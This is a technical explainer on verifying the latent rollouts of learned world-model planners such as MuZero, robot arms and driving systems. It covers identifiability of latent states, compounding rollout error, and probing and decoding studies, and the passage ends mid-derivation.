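# Verifying Latent Reasoning in Planning Systems

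## What a latent rollout is and what it means to verify one

A planning system chooses what to do by predicting where each possible action would lead and taking the one with the best predicted outcome. A chess program can compute its predictions from the rules of chess. Robot arms and cars have no equivalent set of rules, so engineers train a neural network on recorded experience to predict what happens next, and call the network a world model. Some world models predict images, but many predict only *latent states*, which are vectors of numbers that summarize a present or future situation. A chain of predicted latent states is a *latent rollout*. Researchers have built game-playing programs, robots and driving systems that plan with latent rollouts, but a person cannot tell what these systems are predicting by reading the numbers.

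Verifying a latent rollout means gathering evidence on whether its predictions match the world, whether the system's action depended on them, and whether acting on them is safe. Good average performance does not establish any of these, because a car can brake at the right moment even if the rollout's predictions were wrong or did not affect the braking.

### The four parts of a latent planner

The *encoder* $h$ turns an observation $o$, such as a set of camera images, into a latent state:

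$$z_0 = h(o)$$

The *dynamics model* $g$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state:

$$z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t)$$

Applying $g$ repeatedly to a sequence of actions produces the rollout $z_1, z_2, \dots, z_T$. A *cost function* $c$ gives each predicted state a number, higher for worse. (Many systems use a reward instead, higher for better, which only flips the sign.) The *planner* searches for the action sequence with the lowest summed cost:

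$$(a_0^*, \dots, a_{T-1}^*) = \arg\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(z_t)$$

That sum is the plan's *predicted cost*. The true cost is the score the plan gets when the system carries it out, and the formulas don't guarantee that the two match. The letters $h$ and $g$ come from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which describes MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

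Robot planners often simplify the cost to the squared distance between the last state of the rollout and a latent state $z_g$, which the encoder produces from the operator's photograph of the goal, as in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026). There are too many action sequences to try them all, so the planner samples them. In the cross-entropy method, which *DWM* (2026) describes, it draws a batch of sequences from a bell curve, rolls each one out, keeps the few with the lowest cost, refits the bell curve to those and draws again. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses model-predictive control, which means it executes only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new observation and plans again.

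Working systems add components to this basic design. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a memory that carries information forward from earlier observations, and random sampling in the dynamics model, which lets one starting point lead to several different futures. It also includes a *decoder*, a network that turns a latent state back into an image, although the search above can run without one.

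### A car, a van and a pedestrian

Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second past a parked van. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 14 metres ahead. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The encoder turns the camera images into $z_0$. If it works properly, $z_0$ contains the pedestrian's position and direction in some form, along with the car's own speed. If the system had a memory of the kind Oh describes and the cameras had recorded her walking behind the van, $z_0$ might have included information about her even before she reappeared.

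The dynamics model rolls out three candidate plans over two seconds, in half-second steps. If the car holds its speed, it reaches the pedestrian's path after 1.4 seconds. By then, at a walking pace, she is about two metres into the road and directly in front of the car. If the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 8.3 metres, well short of her path. If it swerves, it avoids her but narrowly misses an oncoming cyclist. Suppose the cost function adds 2 points for each half-second of hard braking, 100 for hitting the pedestrian and 30 for the near miss with the cyclist. Braking then totals 8 points, holding speed 100 and swerving 30, so the planner picks braking. The car applies the first half-second of that plan, and the calculation starts again from new images.

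The machine contains only a few vectors and three totals. If the car had driven on, any of the four parts could have been at fault. The encoder might have missed the pedestrian, or the dynamics model might have predicted that she would stop. The cost function might have penalised a collision too lightly. The search might never have tried hard braking, or might have chosen a plan that scored well only because the model was wrong about it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list the same four sources of failure (perception, dynamics, reward design and trajectory optimisation) in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, their survey of reasoning in driving models, and say that it is hard to tell which one failed after an unsafe decision.

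### Rollouts, dynamics tokens and refinement

Tang and colleagues at NVIDIA sorted 130 driving methods by the form reasoning takes between observation and action. Some methods write text, and some produce pictures, maps or marked image regions. Others draw on outside help, such as retrieved traffic rules or messages from other cars. The remaining family, which the survey calls latent-dynamic, keeps its reasoning in learned numbers and has three types.

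*Rollouts* work as in the braking example. World4Drive, the survey's representative case, rolls out a latent future for each of several driving intentions.

*Dynamics tokens* are a small set of learned codes that represent how the scene will change. A model such as DynVLA generates them before the action, where a language model would write out its reasoning. For the car by the van, a few codes might represent something entering the lane from the right, and the network would produce its path from those codes without needing to compare alternatives.

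*Iterative refinement* starts with a rough path and improves it over repeated passes, often using a diffusion model (a network that turns noise into a finished output through small corrections). An early draft might run straight through the pedestrian and a later one stop before reaching her. The only record of this process is the series of drafts and the internal states that produced them. Tang and colleagues doubt that the process counts as reasoning if nobody can link the improvement to reduced risk.

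The difference matters for verification because a rollout contains a predicted state for each time step, which an investigator can in principle compare with what happened then. With tokens, the investigator must first work out what the codes stand for. Refinement may contain no separate prediction of the pedestrian, only plans that avoid her more or less well.

### Why designers accept an unreadable format

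The most obvious reason is speed. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares two planners on a robot arm. The one that used Cosmos, a video-generating model, took 4 minutes to compute a single action with 80 samples per refinement step. The latent planner took 16 seconds with 800 samples and did better on every skill tested. It used roughly 150 times less computing time per sample, though the comparison comes from the latent model's own developers. The gain looks smaller when latent reasoning is compared with written reasoning. Tang and colleagues report that OneVL, a driving model with six latent reasoning positions, took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds. Their planning scores were nearly equal (88.84 and 88.29). Both versions would have been too slow to help the pedestrian, because a car moving at 10 metres per second covers about 45 metres in 4.46 seconds.

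Another reason not to plan in words is that they can be too imprecise about geometry. "A pedestrian is close" fits a distance of 14 metres or 7, and a car with a stopping distance of 8.3 metres needs to distinguish them. Words also group things in ways that are of little use to a driver. Tang and colleagues point out that a trash bin and a stalled car are far apart in language but identical as things to steer around. Images keep the geometry, but a model that predicts them uses computation on details such as bricks and leaves, and Schrittwieser and colleagues considered pixel-level planning computationally intractable in large problems.

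Latent states are also closely tied to control. The dynamics model takes an action as input, and the cost function returns a number that the planner can compare directly, so no sentence has to be translated into steering. These are reasonable grounds for a design choice, but the survey does not establish that latent reasoning improves driving. It contains no experiments of its own and explicitly makes no causal claim that any family is superior.

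### Three properties that can come apart

Tang and colleagues distinguish three properties that a verifier might check. *Grounding* means the internal state correctly reflects the scene and how it will change. *Action-faithfulness* means the action depends on that internal state. *Closed-loop safety* means the system stays safe when its actions change what it observes next, despite delays and accumulating errors.

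Suppose the car's rollout is right in every detail, including the collision at 1.4 seconds, but a separate output network produces the pedal commands and mostly continues the car's recent motion. The car keeps driving because its action does not depend on the prediction, even though the prediction is grounded.

Or suppose the dynamics model predicts that the pedestrian will halt at the edge of the van. Every rollout then shows a free lane, and the planner holds its speed because that plan scores best. Here the action follows faithfully from a false prediction. In the same way, a false prediction about a plastic bag can lead the planner to brake hard.

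A correct prediction that controls the action can still come too late. If planning takes 0.8 seconds, the car travels 8 of the 14 metres before the brakes engage, and it hits her at about 5 metres per second. Conversely, an emergency brake wired to its own radar may stop the car in time while the latent planner predicts an empty road. Because the outcome can be safe even when the rollout is worthless, a clean driving record cannot settle the other two questions.

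A planner can pick the best-scoring rollout and still not be action-faithful. Its choice depends on the latent states, but this doesn't show which of their contents mattered. The car may have braked because the vehicle ahead showed its brake lights, which the encoder stored in the same vector as the pedestrian. Many systems also have a network that proposes actions without looking ahead. In Atari games, MuZero played well even when that network chose the actions alone.

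In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give an exact definition of faithfulness for textual reasoning that also applies to other intermediate states. Reasoning is faithful if, when one step is overwritten with a different value, the action changes as the new value implies and no other channel from the observation restores the old action. For example, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. Faithfulness requires more than functional reasoning, their term for reasoning that improves performance. It also requires more than consistency. A perfect judge of consistency would always find that a faithful system's reasoning agrees with the scene and the action, but a system can produce fully consistent reasoning while computing its action by another route.

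### What a readable trace can and cannot settle

As Tang and colleagues observe, a person can read a chain of text or look at a predicted frame, but cannot do either with a latent rollout. One reason is size. In the robot planner of *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, one latent state consists of 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, or 327,680 numbers, so a four-step rollout for a single candidate plan would contain about 1.3 million. The more serious problem is that nobody assigned those numbers a meaning. If a self-driving car wrote "the lane ahead is clear" or predicted a frame that left out a pedestrian, a passenger could look up and see the mistake. Frames can still mislead, since a realistic picture may get the distances wrong.

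The passenger has checked the sentence's grounding, but not whether it affected the car's path. Recent experiments on vision-language-action models suggest that the written reasoning often has little effect on the path. These models take in camera images, write out some reasoning and then produce a path. In many of them, the part that produces the path receives the images and the car's recent motion along with the text, so it can produce a path without relying on the text.

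Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Over three seconds of simulated driving, the model that reasoned in text scored 92.38 and the one that did not scored 92.60. A model with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.54, apparently by extrapolating from the car's own motion and route. When the researchers replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario, the first model's score fell to 92.17. But an average score can hide changes in individual paths, and the other road users in this simulation did not react to the car.

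Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how much the path changed when they altered the decision in the written reasoning of four existing models. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and expressed the remainder as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The largest effect was 19.46%, in Alpamayo-1.5. Because blanking the cameras is a drastic change, a fifth of its effect is a real influence, but a modest one for text meant to explain the manoeuvre. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters moved the path more than changing its content did (15.65% against 3.26% on average).

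The same study checked whether each model's path went to the side that its text named. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, Alpamayo-1.5's in only 71 of 155. Some of those misses may be small nudges within a lane that a bend in the road outweighed. The ranking is still the opposite of the one from the influence test, where Alpamayo-1.5's text had the most influence on its path and AutoVLA's had little. An inspector who only compared text with path would therefore have trusted the model whose text had less influence on its driving.

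Answering questions about a scene correctly also doesn't show that a model plans well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car and why. It found no correlation across models between accuracy on those questions and accuracy of the planned path, though a sample this small could miss a weak correlation.

One advantage of text is that its edits are easy to interpret. Manalu and colleagues could replace "left" with "right" and know exactly what they had changed, but none of the 327,680 numbers in a latent state is labeled "left".

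## Why training gives latent states no fixed meaning

An investigator could try to label the numbers in a latent state after training by watching which ones change when a pedestrian moves left. Those labels would apply only to that network. Another network could make the same predictions and choose the same actions with completely different numbers in its latent state, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two.

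### The same planner in different coordinates

Take a planner with encoder $h$ and dynamics model $g$. Write $f$ for its *output heads*, the parts that turn a latent state into something the planner can use, such as a cost, an estimate of future reward or a proposed action. Now pick any invertible map $T$, meaning a rule that turns each vector into another and that can be undone. Build a new planner from these parts:

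$$h' = T \circ h, \qquad g'(z, a) = T\big(g(T^{-1}(z), a)\big), \qquad f' = f \circ T^{-1}$$

(The symbol $\circ$ means "applied after".) The new encoder produces $z'_0 = T(z_0)$. If $z'_t = T(z_t)$ at some step of the rollout, then

$$z'_{t+1} = T\big(g(T^{-1}(T(z_t)), a_t)\big) = T\big(g(z_t, a_t)\big) = T(z_{t+1})$$

so the same relation holds at the next step, and therefore at every step. The output heads undo the change, because $f'(z'_t) = f(T^{-1}(T(z_t))) = f(z_t)$. Every plan gets the same predicted cost as before, and the new planner picks the same action.

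The car from the earlier example shows this with numbers. Let its latent state hold the distance $p$ it has travelled, in metres, and its speed $v$, in metres per second. It starts at $(0, 10)$. Over half a second with acceleration $a$, the dynamics model computes

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.5\,v_t + 0.125\,a_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.5\,a_t$$

With hard braking, $a = -6$, the next state is $(4.25, 7)$. An output head computes the distance left to the pedestrian's path as $14 - p$, which gives 9.75 metres.

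Now rotate the coordinates by about 37 degrees, so that the latent state holds $q = 0.8p - 0.6v$ and $r = 0.6p + 0.8v$. The starting state becomes $(-6, 8)$, and the formula for $g'$ gives

$$q_{t+1} = 0.76\,q_t + 0.32\,r_t - 0.2\,a_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = -0.18\,q_t + 1.24\,r_t + 0.475\,a_t$$

Braking leads to $(-0.8, 8.15)$. The new output head computes $14 - (0.8q + 0.6r)$, which is again 9.75 metres.

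Neither $q$ nor $r$ is a position or a speed. Raising $q$ by 1 to move the imagined car along the road would add 0.8 metres to its position but also reduce its speed by 0.6 metres per second. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a household robot. If one latent number mixes the positions of a cup and a knife, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

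Some designs allow less freedom. Robot planners that score a plan by the distance between two latent states have no output head to adjust, so only maps that preserve relative distances, such as rotations, are certain to leave their choices unchanged. Some training methods also force the latent states into a standard bell-curve distribution, which rules out stretching. Both restrictions still allow rotations. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear dynamics, every rotated copy of the correct encoder and dynamics model reaches the same minimum of the training loss, so further training cannot select one copy over another.

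The rotation preserves information. The car's position can still be computed as $0.8q + 0.6r$, but an investigator needs outside measurements of position to find that formula, and has to find a new one for every network.

Coordinates can differ even within a single system. One way to check a rollout is to compare the latent state predicted for a given moment with the encoder's output from the images taken at that moment. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why the two can disagree when a model learns its dynamics only by predicting costs. Suppose the cost is the squared length of the latent vector. For the same moment, the encoder might produce $(3, 4)$ and the dynamics model $(5, 0)$. Both give a cost of 25, so training on costs one step ahead does not penalise the mismatch. Tian and colleagues correct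 it by fitting a matrix that rotates one set of states onto the other. They note that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting costs several steps ahead.

### What a model trained on value can leave out

Training can also let information disappear altogether. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a network of limited size should model only what planning requires, and they defined when two models are interchangeable for that purpose. Let a policy $\pi$ be a rule for choosing actions, and let $v$ be a function that gives each state $s$ a number, typically the total reward the system can expect from there. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}_\pi$ combines the reward $r$ for the next action $A$ with the value of the state $S'$ it leads to:

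$$\mathcal{B}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

The factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Adding policies and functions shrinks the set of models that qualify until only the true one remains, but many models qualify when there are few policies and functions. In a toy world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues derive a formula by which matching the true world on two independent policies and three independent functions reduces that to at most 140.

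*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies a looser requirement, under which a model only has to get the long-run value of each policy right. Many different models meet this requirement, even when it covers every possible policy. If a state consists of a part $x$ that determines value and a part $y$ that never affects it, a model can give $y$ any dynamics. Arbitrary dynamics for $y$ do no harm in the environment the model was trained for, because the best policy in any model that values all policies correctly is also the best policy in that environment. The paper also argues that MuZero's training in effect minimises an upper bound on the error under this looser requirement.

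This freedom becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose some vans in a car's training data carried a ladder on the roof, and no ladder ever fell off. The ladder then made no difference to reward, value or the best action, so the encoder could turn an image with a ladder and an image without one into the same vector. Every rollout, cost and chosen action would then be the same for both images. If the car later followed a van whose ladder was working loose, it would keep the same distance as behind a van with an empty roof. Engineers could not fix this by adding a heavy penalty for falling objects to the cost function, and a probe could not find the ladder, because the input to both would be the same with or without it.

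The encoder need not discard information about the ladder, and a large network might keep it, perhaps because ladders look like other things that do matter. The theory shows only that this kind of training does not ensure that the encoder keeps this information, so finding out whether a particular network has kept it requires a test.

### How errors build up over a rollout

A rollout can go wrong even when the encoder omits nothing, because each prediction starts from the previous one and so errors carry forward. Let $z_k$ be the latent state that the encoder would produce from the real images at step $k$, let $\hat z_k$ be the rollout's prediction of it, and let $d_k$ be the distance between them. Assume that a single prediction from a correct state is off by at most $e$, and that the dynamics model multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L$ in one step.

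The error at step $k$ then has two parts. The model starts from a slightly wrong state, which contributes at most $L\,d_{k-1}$, and it makes a fresh error of at most $e$:

$$d_k \;\le\; \|g(\hat z_{k-1}, a_{k-1}) - g(z_{k-1}, a_{k-1})\| + \|g(z_{k-1}, a_{k-1}) - z_k\| \;\le\; L\,d_{k-1} + e$$

If the rollout starts from a correct state, $d_0 = 0$. The error is then at most $e$ after one step, $e(1 + L)$ after two and $e(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. Summing the series gives

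$$d_k \;\le\; e\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $ke$ when $L = 1$. For $e = 0.01$, $L = 1.1$ and $k = 20$, the bound is about 0.57, or 57 times the error of a single step. The stretch factor matters enormously. With the same $e$ and $k$, the bound is 0.09 for $L = 0.9$, 0.20 for $L = 1$ and 6.3 for $L = 1.3$.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound that also covers random dynamics, by measuring the distance between probability distributions. In this version, $L$ can be the stretch factor of either the model or the real environment, whichever is smaller. The bound can be exact. For example, if the true system multiplies a number by 1.1 at each step and the model does the same but adds 0.01, the error after 20 steps equals the bound.

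One remedy is to predict several steps ahead directly instead of chaining single steps. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) gives a two-term bound on the resulting error in predicted value. For a horizon of 20 steps, direct prediction cuts the multiplier on one term from 190 to 19 but leaves the other at 190. Finding out how fast the rollouts of a trained system such as MuZero decay requires measurement, which the next section covers.

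The bound also has no physical units, which matters for safety. If engineers multiplied every latent number by 10 and adjusted the rest of the network to match, the bound would rise from 0.57 to 5.7, although the car would drive exactly as before. Converting a latent error into metres requires further assumptions, which are covered later with the guarantees.

The bound also measures error against the encoder's own output. If the encoder omits the ladder, the ladder is missing from both the predicted state and the state used to check it, so the measured error can be zero while the ladder is falling onto the road. If the encoder makes a partial mistake, an initial error $d_0$ can add as much as $L^k d_0$ to the error after $k$ steps, which is 6.7 times $d_0$ after 20 steps at $L = 1.1$.

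Finally, $e$ has to hold for every state and every action, whereas a test on recorded data measures the average error for the actions that people took. A planner has to evaluate other actions too, and Zhang and colleagues calculated how much larger the error could be for those. Suppose the recorded actions vary around the driver's usual response with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the planner considers actions that vary with a standard deviation of 1. A model can then have an excess squared error of $\delta$ on the recordings and $\delta/\sigma^2$ on the planner's actions, which is 100 times larger when $\sigma = 0.1$. If every recorded driver braked the same way for a pedestrian, the recordings would not show what happens when a driver does something else. In their simulations, planning errors fell sharply as the recorded actions became more varied.

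A planner's search can make this worse because it favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. The model's error on the chosen plan may therefore be much larger than its error on a typical plan.

### Reconstruction and labelled variables

Designers can protect information by adding a decoder during training and penalising any difference between the picture it produces and the camera's. If the encoder drops the ladder, the decoder cannot draw it and the penalty rises. Tian and colleagues describe such models as retaining all the information about the environment, although background distractions and details irrelevant to control can impair them.

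Retaining everything would require near-perfect reconstruction. The usual penalty averages over pixels, so a distant ladder that covers 500 pixels of a one-megapixel image accounts for only 0.05% of them, and blurring the ladder out barely raises the penalty. Reconstruction also cannot preserve what the camera did not capture, such as a pedestrian behind the van. Nor does it fix the coordinates, because the decoder is another output head and can absorb any change $T$ as the others do.

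Engineers can fix the meaning of a coordinate by training it to match a labelled variable. For example, they can reserve one number in the latent state for the pedestrian's distance in metres and penalise the network whenever that number differs from a laser measurement. Any rotation that mixed this number with speed would then increase the loss. This works only for quantities that engineers thought of in advance and could measure. The encoder can still discard information about anything they left out, such as roof ladders. The labelled number may also be wrong in scenes unlike the training data.

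*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) proves a related result for world models built on frozen image embeddings, the outputs of a vision network that is no longer being trained. An additional training objective aligns one block of the latent state, which matches the true physical factors up to an affine map (a linear mixture plus a constant shift). For the rest of the state, the theorem guarantees only some smooth invertible map, so most choices of $T$ remain possible there.

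The theorem assumes that the learned model reproduces the joint distribution of neighbouring embeddings exactly, that different states produce different distributions of embeddings, and that the embeddings before and after a moment carry enough information about the state. It also requires the alignment objective to be close to its minimum. For a car, whether these conditions hold depends largely on the frozen vision network. If its embeddings do not encode the ladder, states that differ only in the ladder no longer produce different distributions, and the theorem does not apply.

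### Theorems that recover the true state

An identifiability theorem shows that any model that reaches the optimum of its training objective must match the true state up to a simple transformation. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved such a theorem for LeJEPA, a training method that needs neither a decoder nor labels. LeJEPA pulls together the latent states of related observations, such as consecutive video frames, while forcing the overall distribution of latent states to be a standard Gaussian (bell curve). The Gaussian requirement prevents the encoder from giving every image the same vector.

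The theorem assumes that the true variables are independent and Gaussian, that each drifts randomly with a correlation $\rho$ between consecutive frames, and that the latent state has as many numbers as there are true variables. Under these conditions, the best possible encoder produces $Qz$, a rotated or reflected copy of the true state $z$. The proof uses the fact that nonlinear functions of a variable are harder to predict than the variable itself. If $\rho = 0.9$, a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between frames, its quadratic component 0.81 and its cubic component about 0.73, so any nonlinearity in the representation increases the training loss. $T$ can therefore only be a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues also showed that planning in the rotated state gives the same plan as planning in the true state, as long as rotations do not change the costs.

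They also proved a converse, that within the class of worlds they studied, only Gaussian variables allow this guarantee. That is a serious restriction for robots and cars, whose movements follow goals, roads and mechanical limits. In one experiment they trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, the match between the angles and the latent state reached an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 means that a linear formula explains all the variation. When they used recordings of an arm carrying out a task, the angles never explained more than half of the variation in the latent state.

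Predicting the angles from the latent state worked better, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for each joint at the best overall setting. Someone who ran only this test could easily have missed how much of the latent state encoded something other than the angles. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which violation caused the mismatch. For ordinary photographs, whose true variables are unknown, Klindt and colleagues could test only whether a linear formula could recover human-annotated features from the latent state.

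Zhang and colleagues extended the theorem to worlds where actions affect the next state, with $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t$ plus Gaussian noise. Training then recovers both the state and the dynamics, up to one shared rotation. The result requires that the recorded actions vary in every direction and that all parts of the state be similarly predictable. If the model can predict 80% of the variation in the most predictable direction, it must predict more than 64% in the least predictable one. A parked van and a pedestrian could easily differ by more than that, although errors in the simulations rose gradually as this condition failed. Each observation must also determine the complete state, which is a harder condition for cameras to meet because a single photograph shows neither the car's speed nor a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

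Even if all these conditions held, each latent number could still be a mixture of true variables. A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so no test on the distribution of latent states can detect a rotation. Zheng and colleagues address this by looking at which parts of the observation each variable affects. If position affects one set of pixels and colour affects another, two mixtures of them will each affect both sets. Their method chooses the rotation with the fewest such dependencies. It provably recovers every variable up to its sign and order, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and that their effects do not cancel out. These requirements seem hard to meet in raw video. Two pedestrians who can each appear anywhere in the frame affect the same set of pixels over the whole dataset, so the criterion could not separate them.

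The closest theory to MuZero's situation concerns models that learn their state from costs alone. It covers linear quadratic Gaussian control, a classical problem with linear dynamics and observations, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost. The method applies random control inputs and fits the total cost over the next few steps as a quadratic function of recent observations and actions. Factoring the fitted matrix gives an encoder that is correct up to a rotation and a fixed rescaling. The first part of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, by Tian, Zhang and Tedrake (2022), proved that finite data is enough to find a near-optimal controller for tasks of fixed length. The 2026 part covers systems that run indefinitely, and includes a method that learns its dynamics in the style of MuZero. The learned controller's extra cost over the best controller shrinks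 roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

These guarantees require a stable system, control inputs that can influence every part of the state, and observations that reveal every part of it over time. Every part of the state must also eventually affect the cost, which excludes the ladder by assumption. Camera images don't fit this setting, because pixel values are not a linear function of where a pedestrian stands. It would also be unsafe to collect the data by pressing a car's pedals at random in traffic.

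## Decoding and probing hidden states

No theorem yet guarantees what the latent states of a working self-driving car or game-playing program contain, so researchers study them experimentally by training a second network to turn them into something a person can read. A *decoder* produces a picture, while a *probe* produces one chosen quantity, such as a pedestrian's distance. The output is hard to interpret because it reflects both what the latent state contains and what the second network learned during its own training.

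### How to train a probe or a decoder

Suppose engineers have 10,000 frames from the car's cameras, each with a laser measurement $y$ of the distance to the nearest pedestrian. They run the encoder on every frame and store the latent state $z$. A linear probe predicts the distance as a weighted sum:

$$\hat y = w \cdot z + b$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that give the smallest squared error on, say, 8,000 of the frames. The engineers then test the probe on the other 2,000. The usual score compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average distance $\bar y$:

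$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. In the planner with rotated coordinates, training a linear probe for the car's position would give the weights 0.8 and 0.6. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small network, which can decode quantities that the latent state stores in a more complicated form.

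Training a decoder requires no laser data, because its target is the camera image. Engineers can train the decoder after the planner, with the planner's weights frozen, or train the two jointly. Joint training also uses the decoder's errors to update the encoder and the dynamics model.

A decoder or probe tests perception when applied to the encoder's output, and prediction when applied to a state several steps into a rollout. Suppose a probe correctly reads a distance of 14 metres from the first state, but reads 3 metres from the state five steps later, when the true distance was 9. The dynamics model probably caused the error.

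### How MuZero plans

The most detailed decoding study of a planner is of MuZero, which has three networks. Two are the usual encoder $h$ and dynamics model $g$, except that $g$ also predicts the reward for each action. The third, the prediction network $f$, takes a latent state and returns a policy (a probability for each action) and an estimate of the state's value.

MuZero learns from games it plays against itself or, in Atari, alone. Training runs the model forward from a recorded position through the recorded moves and penalises errors in its predicted policies, values and rewards, but doesn't require its latent states to resemble a board.

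To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the latent state of the current position. Each *simulation* follows a path down the tree until it reaches an action not yet tried from that state. The dynamics model computes the next latent state, the prediction network estimates its value, and the search updates the running average of every action on the path with that value.

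At each branching point, the search has to balance actions that look good against actions it has hardly examined. A standard rule picks the action $i$ with the largest value of

$$\bar X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the action's average value so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. Suppose that after 20 tries one move has an average of 0.6 from 16 tries and another has 0.3 from 4. The first scores 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21 and the second 0.3 + 1.22 = 1.52, so the search looks at the weaker move next. MuZero's own rule also gives a larger bonus to moves that the policy favours. When the simulations are finished, it plays a move that the search visited often.

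### Early pictures of MuZero's latent space

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small versions of MuZero on simple control problems. In one of them, MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe the true situation completely. The latent state had four numbers, which the researchers projected into three dimensions and plotted.

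The plots showed the grid of positions and velocities as a bent and stretched sheet. MuZero had largely recovered the two true variables, although it had trained only on rewards. It had also rearranged the grid so that situations of similar value lay close together.

The researchers then traced one successful drive twice, first by encoding every real observation along the route, and then by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics model predict the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted path ran through a different region of the latent space. The same mismatch occurred repeatedly in other experiments.

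This mismatch did surprisingly little harm. The agents still solved the problem when they saw real observations only at every tenth step. But a probe trained only on encoder outputs may incorrectly decode predicted states that lie elsewhere in the latent space, and the investigator would then attribute the probe's error to the dynamics model.

de Vries and colleagues tried two ways of bringing the paths together. One penalised the distance between them directly, and the other added a decoder that had to recover the true observation from each predicted state. Both brought the paths closer and sped up learning on MountainCar, though neither helped on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart.

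### Decoding MuZero's predictions in five games

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) applied the decoder method to Go on a 9x9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They trained each decoder jointly with its planner to reproduce the real observation, both from the encoder's state and from the states after one to five steps of rollout. In the Atari games, they weighted the decoder's error 25 times as heavily as in the board games and added a penalty that kept predicted and encoded states aligned.

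For each game, they also trained a version without a decoder to see whether decoding changed the quality of play. The table gives Elo ratings for the board games, with the version without a decoder fixed at 1,000, and average scores for the Atari games. The last column shows results when the search used far more simulations than the usual 400 or fewer.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Effect of a very large search |
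|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9x9) | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stronger play |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Stronger play |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Weaker play |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Weaker play |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | No change |

The decoder did not consistently weaken play. The 89-point Elo advantage, which corresponds to winning about 62% of games, probably did not come from decoding. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the two added penalties in Go, ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

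For positions like those late in training, the decoders drew the stones on the Go and Gomoku boards accurately. The Atari pictures had roughly the right outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. Positions from the beginning of training, which the finished networks rarely encountered, came out worse in every game, and some boards had blurry stones in the wrong places.

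In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for the first few steps of the rollout but were blurry by 20 steps. The Atari pictures had more errors at 10 steps and more again at 20, especially in small moving objects such as the ghosts and the ball. When Guei and colleagues plotted whole games, the board-game rollouts stayed close to the real course of play even when they started from the first move. The Atari rollouts matched at five steps but drifted badly over longer stretches.

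The training rollouts are also five steps long, which probably explains part of the pattern. This complicates the result, because the decoder's penalty trained the dynamics model to preserve the picture for exactly that long.

### How search copes with wrong predictions

Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions inside a Gomoku search tree. Legal positions produced clear boards, but positions the search reached through illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, produced blurry ones. Some branches continued past the end of the game. In one, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

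A bad picture therefore does not imply a bad value, and MuZero chooses moves by value. It also averages many values before choosing. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of a move and $\delta_{i,t}$ the error in the estimate from simulation $t$. The average is then

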